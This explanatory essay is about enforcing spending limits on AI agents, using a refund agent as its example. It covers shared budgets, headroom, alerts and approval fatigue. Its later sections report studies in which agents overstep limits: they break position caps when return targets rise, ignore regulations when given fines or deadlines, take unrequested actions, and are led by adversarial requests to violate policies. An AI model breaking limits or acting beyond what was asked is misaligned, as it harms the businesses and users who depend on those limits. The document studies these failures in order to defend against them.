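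| Limit | Maximum | Total so far | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| This order | $500 | $150 | $350 |
| This customer, 30 days | $1,000 | $780 | $220 |
| All refunds, 24 hours | $20,000 | $9,000 | $11,000 |

The gateway rejects the request because the customer's limit has only $220 left. The per-order limit has the smallest maximum, but it doesn't decide this case. People often call this "the tightest limit wins", and the tightest limit can change from one request to the next.

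Lens' *Spending Controls*, the documentation for a platform that runs agents, applies this rule to their model costs. In its example, an organisation may spend $5,000 a month, each team $1,000 and each agent $100. An agent that reaches $100 stops while the rest of its team continues, and when a team reaches $1,000, all of its agents stop. Twelve agents spending $84 each would exhaust their team's $1,000 without any of them reaching its own limit. An alert should therefore name the limit that caused the stop, or the owner may waste time looking for a fault in an agent that was working normally.

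OpenAI's earlier rules for ChatGPT Enterprise worked the opposite way. A workspace owner could give an employee several roles, each with its own limit, and the most permissive one applied. In OpenAI's example, one role had an alert at 500 credits and another had a hard cap at 600. A person with both roles got the alert and no cap. The system treated the alert as more permissive, despite its lower number, because an alert never blocks anyone. A role with no limit also overrode the cap, and OpenAI advised owners to put limits even on experimental roles.

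OpenAI has since replaced this arrangement with one that checks first for a limit set for the individual user, then for the highest limit among the user's groups, and then for the workspace default. A user with no individual limit who belongs to groups with limits of 7,000 and 8,000 credits gets 8,000, even if the workspace default is 5,000. A separate cap on the workspace's total spending applies regardless of these limits.

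The permissive rule can make sense for these limits because they ration a useful service, and someone who does two jobs may need the larger allowance. Software permissions usually combine the same way, and joining a second group normally gives a person more access. But the rule is dangerous for an agent that pays refunds. If a developer gave the agent a second role for testing, with an alert and no maximum, the $20,000 maximum that the manager had signed for would no longer apply, even though nobody had edited it. Before signing, a limit owner should ask what happens when two limits cover the same action, and have someone test the answer.

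Settings pages also need careful wording. In OpenAI's current system, "No limit" for a group means its members fall back to the workspace default, but for extra usage beyond the credits a company has bought, it means there is no cap.

### Dividing an allowance among agents

An agent can hand part of its work to other agents, often called sub-agents. After the kettle fault, the shop's agent might start three sub-agents to work through the complaints. If each sub-agent received a copy of the $20,000 maximum, the four agents together could pay out $80,000. Nobody would have raised the limit, but its scope would have changed from all refunds to each agent's refunds.

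Concordat, an open-source library for controlling agents, avoids such copying. As Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, explains, an agent that hands over work must split its budget, and the library removes the sub-agent's share from the parent's. If the shop's agent gives $5,000 to each of three sub-agents, it keeps $5,000. At any later moment,

what all four agents have spent + what all four have left = $20,000.

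The library also does not allow a sub-agent to have an unlimited budget for anything that is limited for its parent, because a single handover would otherwise remove the limit.

Any system that divides allowances also has to reject negative amounts. An early version of Concordat accepted them, so a parent holding $20,000 could have given a sub-agent −$5,000 and ended up with $25,000. Sikaroudi fixed the error in the next release. It is a good test case for other systems, since a language model can easily produce a stray minus sign.

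If the shop divides $20,000 among its sub-agents, one may run out while another has $4,000 it doesn't need, and deserving customers wait. Alternatively, all the sub-agents can draw on a shared total of $20,000, with the gateway keeping count. Customers are then less likely to wait, but a single faulty sub-agent can use up everyone's allowance. Two sub-agents may also request the last $500 at the same moment; reservations solve this by deducting each amount before its refund runs. The shop could combine the two arrangements by keeping the shared total and setting a maximum of $8,000 for each sub-agent. The three maximums add up to more than the total, which is safe as long as the gateway checks both the total and each sub-agent's maximum.

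### Remembering past actions

The four $450 refunds on the espresso machine are identical tool calls. A rule based only on the current call has the same result each time, so it can either allow all four or refuse all four. To allow the first and refuse the second, the gateway needs a record of earlier calls.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to much more than amounts. The system, which comes mainly from Google, writes rules for each task a user gives an agent and checks every tool call against them. In one example, a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A simple list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, and the agent could then send any sum to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender, and for an amount, listed in last week's entries.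 When an agent repeats an action, the software can also keep a list of the calls and their results for later checks, so a rule could in principle add up the amounts.

In tests that assumed an attacker already controlled the agent completely, Sapien's rules blocked 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks, compared with 83–87% for lists of permitted tools. On the longer tasks of the Toolathlon benchmark, the full run showed 65% for Sapien and 32% for the lists. The difference isn't due to memory alone, because Sapien's rules also restrict the details of each call and the lists don't. With Sapien, the agent completed only one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than an agent without any controls.

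Each set of Sapien's rules covers one task. If the shop treats every customer conversation as a task, that is enough for a limit per conversation, but a limit of $20,000 a day needs a record that carries over between conversations. The gateway should keep this record, with the amount, time, order, customer and agent for every refund. The model's prompt is unsuitable because a new conversation usually starts with an empty history and a long one may drop its earliest entries. Kurady and colleagues add that a check should recalculate the total from the gateway's original entries. A check that relied on another step's summary would repeat any mistake in it.

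### Other accounts and other sessions

How much a total can prevent depends on where its boundary lies. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves this for a scheme in which an agent pays a risk charge before each action, much as a customer pays an insurer. Let *E* be the total so far, *a* the next amount and Φ(*x*) the charge for a total of *x*. The charge for the next action is

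Φ(*E* + *a*) − Φ(*E*).

The charges for a series of actions add up to the charge for the final total minus the charge for the starting total, because the charges for the intermediate totals cancel. Suppose the first $500 of refunds is free and every dollar above it costs 10 cents. A single refund of $1,800 costs $130. Four refunds of $450 cost $0, $40, $45 and $45, also $130 in total. If the charge depended only on the size of each refund, the four would cost nothing. The ordinary rule for a hard maximum has the same property, because the total is $1,800 either way.

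The proof holds only inside a defined boundary, such as one legal entity, one rolling window, one category of action and one currency. Chen notes that it doesn't automatically prevent splitting actions across sessions, legal entities or intermediary agents. Someone has to draw the boundary so that related actions fall inside it, for example by combining accounts under the same control.

A limit per customer can be hard to apply because one person may hold several accounts. If someone opens four, the shop counts four customers and gives each a $1,000 allowance. Kurady and colleagues point out that with aliases or multiple accounts, even a complete record produces the wrong total, because the software groups the entries incorrectly. The shop can link accounts that share a payment card or delivery address. This will catch some abuse, but it will also merge flatmates and families, some of whom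 will lose refunds they deserve.

If the software keeps a separate total for each conversation, a customer can start again from zero by opening a new chat. Attaching the total to the order prevents this, because the order number stays the same however often the customer returns.

The daily maximum doesn't depend on identifying customers. If someone opened 50 accounts and collected $500 through each on a day with no other refunds, the first 24 payments would total $12,000, which is still within the operating limit. The 25th would exceed it and send the limit owner a flag, and the gateway would refuse the 41st. The limits cover only payments that pass through the gateway. If a member of staff, or another agent with its own login, pays refunds directly through the payment provider's website, those amounts don't count towards any of the shop's limits.

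## The operating limit and the headroom above it

The shop bases its $12,000 operating limit on the demand for refunds, because an ordinary busy day shouldn't trigger an alert. It bases its $20,000 hard maximum on the loss that the business can accept. The shop works out the two figures separately, then checks whether the headroom between them gives someone enough time to act.

### From demand up to the operating limit

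Suppose refunds over the past year averaged $8,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $1,500. The standard deviation measures how widely the daily totals spread around their average. A limit of $12,000 is

(12,000 − 8,000) ÷ 1,500 = 2.67

standard deviations above the average. If the totals follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, they pass that level by chance on about 0.4% of days. Moving the limit by $1,000 changes the number of false alarms a great deal.

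| Operating limit | Standard deviations above average | Days that cross it by chance |
|---|---|---|
| $11,000 | 2.00 | 2.3%, about eight a year |
| $12,000 | 2.67 | 0.4%, one or two a year |
| $13,000 | 3.33 | 0.04%, about one every six years |

A lower limit would catch smaller faults. At $12,000, a fault that adds $3,000 to an average day goes unnoticed. The shop accepts the lower sensitivity because the limit owner can properly investigate one or two false alarms a year.

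Real totals often have a fatter upper tail than the bell curve, because one faulty product can bring in dozens of claims on the same day. A lognormal distribution, which has such a tail, puts about 1.1% of days above $12,000, or four a year, with the same average and standard deviation. For a distribution of any shape, the share is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 2.67²), or about 12%. The shop can avoid guessing the shape by sorting its last 365 daily totals and setting the limit just above the third-highest, which only two days exceeded. It should first remove any days on which fraud or a known fault inflated the total, or those days will raise the limit and allow the same thing to happen again.

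Seasonal peaks matter more than the shape of the curve. If January returns raise the average to $11,000 and the standard deviation to $2,000, the total passes $12,000 on about 31% of days, and the owner gets nine or ten flags that month. A separate January limit, set 2.67 standard deviations above the January average, would be about $16,300. The hard maximum stays at $20,000 because the shop can't afford a larger loss in January than in other months, so the headroom shrinks to about $3,700 for the month.

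These percentages are for calendar days. A gateway that keeps a rolling 24-hour total checks it against the limit throughout the day, so it will record somewhat more crossings.

### From loss down to the hard maximum

To set the hard maximum, the manager starts with the most that the shop could wrongly pay out in a day and still meet its other bills. Suppose that is $25,000. The gateway can let the total run past its limit when several refunds are in progress at once, so the manager subtracts the worst overshoot. With up to ten simultaneous refunds of up to $500 each,

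hard maximum = accepted daily loss − worst overshoot = $25,000 − (10 × $500) = $20,000.

A manager who enters a hard maximum of $20,000 in the gateway is therefore accepting a loss of $25,000 and should sign for the larger figure. If the shop lowered its limit on single refunds from $500 to $200, the worst overshoot would fall to $2,000, and the hard maximum could rise to $23,000 for the same accepted loss.

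On an ordinary day, demand won't come near $20,000, which is eight standard deviations above the average. A total that high means something has changed, such as fraud or a bad batch of kettles.

### Reaction time

The headroom is useful only if someone can act before the agent has used it up. The time available is

reaction time = headroom ÷ fastest possible spending rate.

The fastest rate matters because a fault or a fraud won't be limited to the usual rate. If the agent can pay two refunds a minute at $500 each, it can spend $1,000 a minute and use up the $8,000 of headroom in eight minutes. In that time the limit owner has to notice the message, find out what is happening and stop the agent.

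Eight minutes is probably too short. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London took about 15 minutes to discover and cancel a mistaken order, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank regulator, fined the firm £33.88 million. A shop manager at dinner would take longer than the trader, who was at work and had typed the order personally.

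Capping the rate at $4,000 an hour gives the shop two hours to react instead of eight minutes. The cap shouldn't interfere with normal work, which averages about $330 an hour over the whole day.

The two-hour figure is based on the agent spending at an even pace. With a rolling one-hour cap, it could pay out $4,000 in the first four minutes, wait for those refunds to drop out of the window, and pay out the other $4,000 just after the hour, using up the headroom in 64 minutes. A cap that reset on the hour would not help, because the agent could pay out $4,000 on each side of the reset and use up the headroom in eight minutes. A rolling cap of $1,000 per quarter-hour allows the same hourly total in smaller bursts, and the headroom lasts at least an hour and three-quarters.

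The formula also gives the headroom needed for a known response time. If the owner needs 90 minutes to respond at night and the agent's spending is capped at $4,000 an hour, the headroom has to be at least $6,000. Without the cap, an agent spending $1,000 a minute would need $90,000 of headroom.

### When demand exceeds the loss figure

Suppose the shop grows until refunds average $16,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $3,000. The demand calculation would then give an operating limit of $24,000, which is above the hard maximum. If nothing else changed, the gateway would start refusing refunds on about one day in eleven.

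An engineer could solve the problem by raising the hard maximum, but the amount the shop can afford to lose may not have grown with its sales. To keep $8,000 of headroom above $24,000, the maximum would have to be $32,000 and the accepted loss $37,000. The manager may be willing to approve those amounts, but should decide that on financial grounds before anyone edits the gateway.

Otherwise the agent has to do less. For example, staff could handle every refund above $150. If those made up 40% of the value, the agent's average would fall to $9,600 and its standard deviation to perhaps $1,800. The operating limit would then be $14,400, well below $20,000.

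The shop can set a separate allowance for a known event. If it recalls 300 kettles sold at $50 each, it can set aside $15,000 that the agent may use only for those 300 orders. The shop owes customers this money, so it doesn't need to come out of the allowance for errors. If none of these measures is enough, the shop still has to set the operating limit below the hard maximum, accept more flags, and plan for staff to take over on days when the agent stops.

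### What can happen in the headroom

When the total enters the headroom, the gateway can restrict the agent as well as notify the owner. The times below assume the agent can pay two refunds a minute.

| Response above $12,000 | What changes | Shortest time to $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Notify only | Nothing, apart from the flag | 8 minutes |
| Slow down | At most $1,000 in any quarter-hour | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
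| Ask for approval | A person confirms each refund above $100 | 40 minutes, if the person approves none |
| Narrow the permitted actions | The largest single refund falls to $100 | 40 minutes |

*AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends "graduated throttling", in which software reduces the rate of an agent's calls as spending approaches the budget. The advice concerns running costs, but the same approach also works for refunds. AWS uses throttling to slow heavy but normal traffic when high usage is sustained, and automatic cut-offs to stop single faulty sessions that have run away.

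The shop could tighten the rate in steps. It might allow $4,000 an hour until the total reaches $16,000, then $2,000 an hour until $18,000, then $1,000 an hour. At a steady pace, the headroom would last four hours. Customers who deserve refunds would wait, but a few hours' delay does most people little harm. Slowing down would be less suitable for an agent that books couriers or answers urgent complaints.

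Requiring approval lets a person make the final decision, but the headroom covers about 200 refunds of the usual size, too many for staff to check one by one. With an approval threshold of $100, staff review only the larger refunds.

Narrowing the permitted actions works even when no one is available. Besides lowering the maximum refund, the gateway could require a warehouse scan of the returned item before it allows payment. This would do little about a flood of genuine returns, but it would stop most people who had only found wording that makes the agent pay. The gateway has to enforce the narrower rules itself, because telling the agent how much remains may make it more careful but doesn't limit what it can pay out.

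### An alert is not a cap

Many products offer a two-level arrangement like the shop's. Fastly pairs its $400 monthly block on an engineer's AI spending with a warning at $300. At the warning level, the account's administrators receive an email, but requests continue. The block lasts until the next month or until someone raises the limit. Fastly advises setting the block at a figure you are willing to interrupt someone over.

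Fastly's warning comes at 75% of the blocking limit, the shop's at 60%, and the first one in Bernstein's coding tool at 80%. These percentages don't show whether anyone has time to respond. An engineer who spends $400 evenly over 30 days takes about a week to spend the last $100. Fastly's example also caps requests at 500 a minute. A looping agent that made that many at 10 cents each would spend the same $100 in two minutes.

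The two levels also need different mechanisms. Microsoft compares a budget alert to a smoke detector and says that an agent also needs a circuit breaker. Microsoft's ordinary budget tool uses billing data, which arrives after the money is spent, while a limit checked on each request can block the next one. The billing data is still useful because it includes the customer's real prices and credits, and finance staff can reconcile it with the invoice.

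OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform*, a guide to configuring its service from text files, makes the same distinction. In its example, OpenAI emails a named address when a project's monthly spending reaches $200, but requests still go through. The guide calls these alerts "notifications, not hard limits" and tells customers to define a response for each threshold. The configuration file gives the threshold in cents, so $200 is written as 20000. Someone who typed 200 would get an alert at $2, and after a few such alerts the team would start ignoring the emails.

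According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a monthly spend limit stops requests only if an administrator also switches on an option to enforce it. For a refund agent, the safest way to check that a maximum is enforced is to set a test maximum of $50, request a $60 refund and see whether the money goes out.

### What a flag should contain

In the same Citigroup order, a warning reached the right person and still failed. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's conduct regulator, the FCA (2024), the trader had typed a figure in the field for units instead of the one for value. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden.

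Hard blocks, which the trader could not override, stopped $248 billion of the order. The rest went through to the firm's trading software, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a hard block on the order's total value would have stopped all of it, but the desk had none. Monitoring also failed, because one team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts and another team, covering for absent colleagues, did not react to 284 alerts about orders above $25 million each.

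A single line with the order's total value would have been more useful than 711 warnings about its parts. For the refund agent, a good flag might read:

> Refunds passed $12,000 at 2:10 p.m. The usual total by this time is $4,500. In the last hour, the agent made 81 refunds totaling $3,900. At this pace, it will stop at about 4:15 p.m. Of the 81 refunds, 66 were for one kettle model, and the warehouse has received 9 of those kettles. You can let the agent continue, slow it down or stop it.

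This shows the owner how unusual the day is and how long there is to decide. The kettle and warehouse figures are the most useful because they separate the two likely explanations. If the warehouse had received 60 of the kettles, the owner would suspect a bad batch. With only nine back, customers may still be posting theirs, or someone may have found a way to claim refunds without returning anything. The flag should link to the largest refunds so that the owner can check them.

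Camunda's *Detect off-rail agents*, documentation for software that runs business processes, makes a similar distinction between two kinds of agent that approach a limit on model calls. One is working steadily through a long task, and the other keeps calling the same tool with the same inputs. Camunda recommends investigating before the agent reaches the hard limit. If normal work often comes close to the limit, the company should raise it deliberately instead of dismissing the warnings. Raising it for a stuck agent only lets the agent waste more model calls.

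A person should also have to do something specific to dismiss a flag. In automated trading, firms must have hard blocks and may add "soft blocks" at lower thresholds. ESMA, the European financial markets regulator, recommends in guidance published by its Dutch counterpart, AFM, that a trader who overrides a soft block should have to make an active input, such as entering the order's details again. The shop could ask the owner to type the reason for continuing, which takes seconds and leaves a record for later reviews.

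### Alert fatigue and approval fatigue

People respond less when they receive more alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Each clinician typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

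The study was observational, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of the effect. Clinicians who saw more patients weren't less responsive, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. These results suggest the problem is the number and repetition of alerts, more than overwork or the age of the warning. The shop should therefore send one flag when the total enters the headroom and perhaps another at $16,000. Flagging every refund after the total passes $12,000 could mean 200 flags in a day.

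A company with dozens of agents will still get many flags and has to decide which to read first. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested ways of ranking security alerts on eight datasets. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks an alert from a real attack above a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking by severity alone scored 0.72 on average. Combining severity with the number, variety and rarity of a machine's alerts, and whether they came at regular intervals, scored 0.92. For refunds, a limit crossing that coincides with new accounts and an unfamiliar delivery address deserves attention before one that involves only a large total.

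Requests for approval produce a similar problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

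An automated check that Anthropic sells, run by another model, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people guarding real money may do better than they did. If they did no better than the testers, a person reviewing sixteen fraudulent $500 refunds in the shop's headroom would stop about two.

Users often respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 problem reports and attributes 105 of them partly to how users reviewed agents' actions. Eighty of these involved automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic finding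 that even new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval.

Fatigue doesn't explain everything, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved 40% of these seven. A second group, for whom a model had already cleared some of the safe actions, approved 46%. A third group wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, and approved 67% of the requests their rules referred to them.

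The first group had the most requests and approved the smallest share, the opposite of what we would expect if fatigue drove approvals. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, and some of its stricter members never saw the requests because they had forbidden the actions outright. But even if those forbidden actions count as refusals, about 60% of the unrequested actions in that group went ahead. Most members had chosen "ask" for most types of action, which Yan concludes keeps a choice open without deciding anything in advance. A manager who requires approval for the whole headroom likewise postpones the decision until a busy afternoon, when there is less time to think.

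The shop can still use approvals for a few large refunds. Anthropic's users, who approve nearly every command, reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people examine requests that are rare and substantial. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that permission requests should show whether an action is recoverable and give a stronger warning if it isn't. The shop could mark store credit as cancellable and a completed bank transfer as final.

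### When the headroom becomes the new normal

A common objection to headroom is that people get used to it. After the total passes the $12,000 operating limit on a few days and nothing terrible happens, everyone treats $20,000 as the real limit. Someone then raises the operating limit to stop the emails, which leaves no useful warning when a real fault occurs.

Experience with security alerts suggests that the worry is justified. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) follows nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, a circumstance in which the rule no longer raises an alert. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions remain in force after three years. Many exclusions may be correct,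 but maintainers withdrew them no faster when the rule was the only one covering a particular kind of attack.

The shop can answer the objection by counting crossings and deciding in advance how many will trigger a review. Bank regulation has a well-developed version of this. Banks estimate a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of days, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* has them count the days they exceed it. About 2.5 such days in 250 trading days would be normal.

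| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier for the bank's capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5–9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00, or the bank may lose permission to use its model |

The bank must document and explain every exception, including those in the green zone. The consequences also become more severe as exceptions accumulate, so a bank can't avoid them by treating exceptions as routine.

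For the refund agent, the normal distribution predicts about 1.4 crossings a year. Four or more would happen by chance in only about 5% of years, so the shop could hold a review at the fourth crossing in any 12 months. If the totals have the fatter lognormal tail, a fourth crossing is more likely than not, and the review will show that the original calculation was too optimistic. Until the review is done, the gateway could slow refunds in the headroom as well as send the flag, which gives the owner a reason not to delay the review.

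The review should look at what caused each crossing of the operating limit. Growth in sales may justify a higher limit, but a fault needs fixing and a seasonal peak needs its own limit. The owner's past decisions to continue are weak evidence that the limit is too low. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and the same could be true of a person answering flags.

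Raising the operating limit also leaves the owner less time to react, because the hard maximum stays the same. At $14,000, the headroom is $6,000, so with spending at a steady $4,000 an hour the owner has an hour and a half instead of two hours. The shop can have each increase expire after a set period, such as 30 days, with the limit returning to $12,000 unless the person entitled to raise it does so again.

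## A limit written in the prompt

The cheapest way to limit the refund agent is to add a sentence to its system prompt, such as "Never refund more than $500 on one order or $20,000 in one day." This takes a minute and needs no engineer. The argument for also enforcing the maximum outside the agent has three premises:

1. A loss above the maximum is unacceptable to the business.
2. An agent still exceeds a limit that its prompt states, at a rate nobody can bound in advance.
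3. A check outside the agent can bound the loss.

If all three hold, the business should enforce its maximum outside the agent, even if the prompt also includes it. Whether a company needs this outside check depends on how large the loss could be and how reliably the agent follows the prompt, while the check's ability to bound the loss is an engineering question.

### When a larger loss is unacceptable

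The shop's manager based the $20,000 maximum on what the business can afford to lose, so a larger loss is unacceptable almost by definition. Still, businesses accept small chances of very large losses, such as a fire, and buy insurance against them instead of closing. The manager could treat overspending by the agent the same way, as an unlikely event with a price, but would need an estimate of how unlikely it is. Nobody has records for refund agents comparable to the long records insurers have of shop fires.

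Many smaller limits can simply be written in the prompt. Suppose the agent can add a voucher of $10, $15 or $20 to an apology, and the shop would like it to stick to $10. If the agent makes 20 apologies a day and always adds $20 instead, it costs the shop an extra $200 a day. A sentence in the prompt is good enough here because the voucher tool caps each voucher at $20 and the shop cares only about the average.

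### What a 1% breach rate adds up to

Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of breaking a limit on each of 200 independent occasions in a day. The chance of a day without a breach is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

The shop would average two breaches a day. For 99% of days to have no breaches, the chance of a breach on each occasion would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

Showing that a rate is so low takes a lot of testing. If *n* independent trials produce no breach, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 therefore takes about 60,000 trials without a breach. At 10 cents of computing each, the trials would cost $6,000, which some companies would gladly pay. But the result would hold only for the model, the prompt and the sort of customer in the test.

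The 13% figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because most of the shop's 200 refunds are for about $40, far below the $500 limit. If only ten customers a day ask for more than $500, 90% of days pass without a breach.

The assumption of independence errs in the other direction, because wording that works on the agent once will probably work again, and customers can share it. An average rate of 1% could come from 99 days without a breach and one day on which every attempt succeeds. The manager would then see far fewer bad days than if breaches were independent, but a much larger loss on the worst day.

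### How many violations remain

Published experiments agree that a rule in the prompt prevents many violations. They differ greatly on how many remain.

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) set rules for how Claude Sonnet 5 could use tools in simulated business software. One of the ten families of rules caps amounts, for example by forbidding any single transfer above $500. Another model wrote requests designed to make the agent break a rule while using a permitted tool. When the prompt left the rules out, the agent had no way of knowing them and broke them in 98.5% of 535 episodes. With the rules in the prompt, the rate fell to 14.8%. It was 13.2% in a second set of 152 episodes.

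The 14.8% covers all ten families, so the rate for amounts alone may differ. Ordinary customers also don't write requests meant to defeat a rule, although a fraudster would. The rules also made the agent less useful. It refused about 9% of legitimate requests after seeing them, and none before.

Shang and colleagues also tested language models as guards that read each proposed tool call and could block it. Three off-the-shelf models let violations through in 10% to 17% of episodes, and a guard the team trained for the task did so in about 8%. Such a guard sits outside the agent, but its decisions still depend on how a model interprets text. It therefore makes breaches less frequent but does not cap the loss the way code that compares two numbers can.

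Some violations happen because the prompt states a rule without the facts needed to apply it. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested five models as office assistants on 60 risky tasks each. In one task, a user asks the assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder is for HR and managers only, but nothing the assistant can read shows this. Across all tasks, 286 of the 300 runs (95.3%) ended in a violation when the prompt contained no rules, compared with 122 of 300 (40.7%) when it contained general rules. With general rules, the rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

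Because Wu and Gong withheld the facts on purpose, their figures measure missing information at least as much as disobedience. The shop's daily limit also depends on information the agent lacks, because a new conversation starts without the day's total. A developer could insert the running total into each prompt, but if ten conversations are open at once, the figure soon goes out of date.

The paper also tests an outside check, Sentinel, that has the full record of files, contacts and their restrictions. It caught 267 of 304 violations and wrongly stopped or queried five of 295 harmless runs. Of the 37 violations it missed, 24 fell in gaps in its rules, so an outside check needs complete rules as well as complete facts.

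A third experiment, reported in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), added a gateway to an agent that already had the whole policy in its prompt. It used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an agent to change airline bookings or shop orders. The agent was an open model with 26 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Software translated the written policy into the gateway's checks on tool calls.

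| Record-changing calls that broke the policy | Prompt only | Prompt and gateway | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 26-fold |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% | 4.5-fold |

Part of the difference depends on how strictly one reads a clause about customer confirmation. Under a more lenient reading, the airline rate without the gateway is 36.8%, and the reductions are 14-fold and 2.6-fold. With the gateway, the agent also made 116 changes to airline bookings instead of 353, yet it succeeded more consistently when it repeated the same task.

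The gateway refuses everything its rules forbid, so any remaining violation was one the translated rules didn't cover. A daily maximum is much easier to write down completely than an airline's policy on changes and cancellations, so the 6.9% is probably a poor guide to how often a numerical maximum would fail.

### The same limit under different pressures

These averages conceal how much depends on the situation. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, put eight models in charge of decisions in simulated economies, including the trades of an investment fund. The fund had a position limit, which caps the share of its money in any one asset. The researchers kept the decision and the cap the same and varied where the pressure to break the cap came from:

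- In the spontaneous setting, the agent has a target for returns and nobody suggests breaking the cap.
- In the user-requested setting, the user explicitly asks for a trade that breaks it.
- In the "NPC-pressured" setting, named after the non-player characters of video games, the user's request is legitimate but someone else, such as a manager or client, pushes the agent towards a breach.

The table shows how often the agents broke the cap, as a share of the decisions they carried out. The last column covers periods 11 to 20 of a separate 30-period test, in which the target for returns rose every ten periods. During those periods, no trade within the cap could meet the target.

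| Model | Spontaneous | User-requested | NPC-pressured | Target out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 42% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 12% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 81% | 100% |

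All eight models kept to the cap when the user explicitly asked them to break it, including the two that broke it more than 90% of the time when left alone. A company that tested the models only by asking them to break the cap would have given all of them a perfect score.

The pattern was reversed for minimum wages. The same eight models set an illegal wage in at most 25% of decisions in the spontaneous setting, but in 44% to 100% when the user asked for one. A tester who concluded from the position limits that user requests are harmless would have been wrong about wages.

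The effect of the rising target is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on a measured breach rate. All eight models kept to the cap for the first ten periods, and they kept to it throughout comparison runs with a constant target. As the target rose, most went from no breaches to a breach rate of 90% or more within a single phase. GPT-5.4's earlier rate of 2% was measured correctly, but it did not predict the later rate of 100%.

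These are simulations, and the refund agent has no return to maximise. But a shop could easily give it a customer-satisfaction target that it can meet only by refunding too much. Managers can reduce this risk by checking that the agent can reach its targets within its limits.

The words around a limit matter too. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. In the prompt, a state regulation "requires" certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. Certified vendors charged at least $5,200 for the order, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. With this plain command and no other pressure, ten of the twelve models recommended a certified vendor every time.

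The researchers then added to the prompt that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

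Urgency had an even larger effect. When the prompt mentioned the regulation neutrally, along with the small fine, and an employee cited a deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. After the researchers added an instruction to follow all laws regardless of the user's request, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance. Across the experiments, 96% of the violating answers mentioned the rule, so forgetting it doesn't explain the failures.

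In the shop's prompt, "Refunds above $500 are not allowed; pass them to staff" would be a modest improvement on explaining what an excessive refund costs the shop, because the explanation invites the model to weigh that cost against an unhappy customer. Better wording won't remove the pressure, though, since many people who want a refund are in a hurry.

### The evidence in favour of prompts

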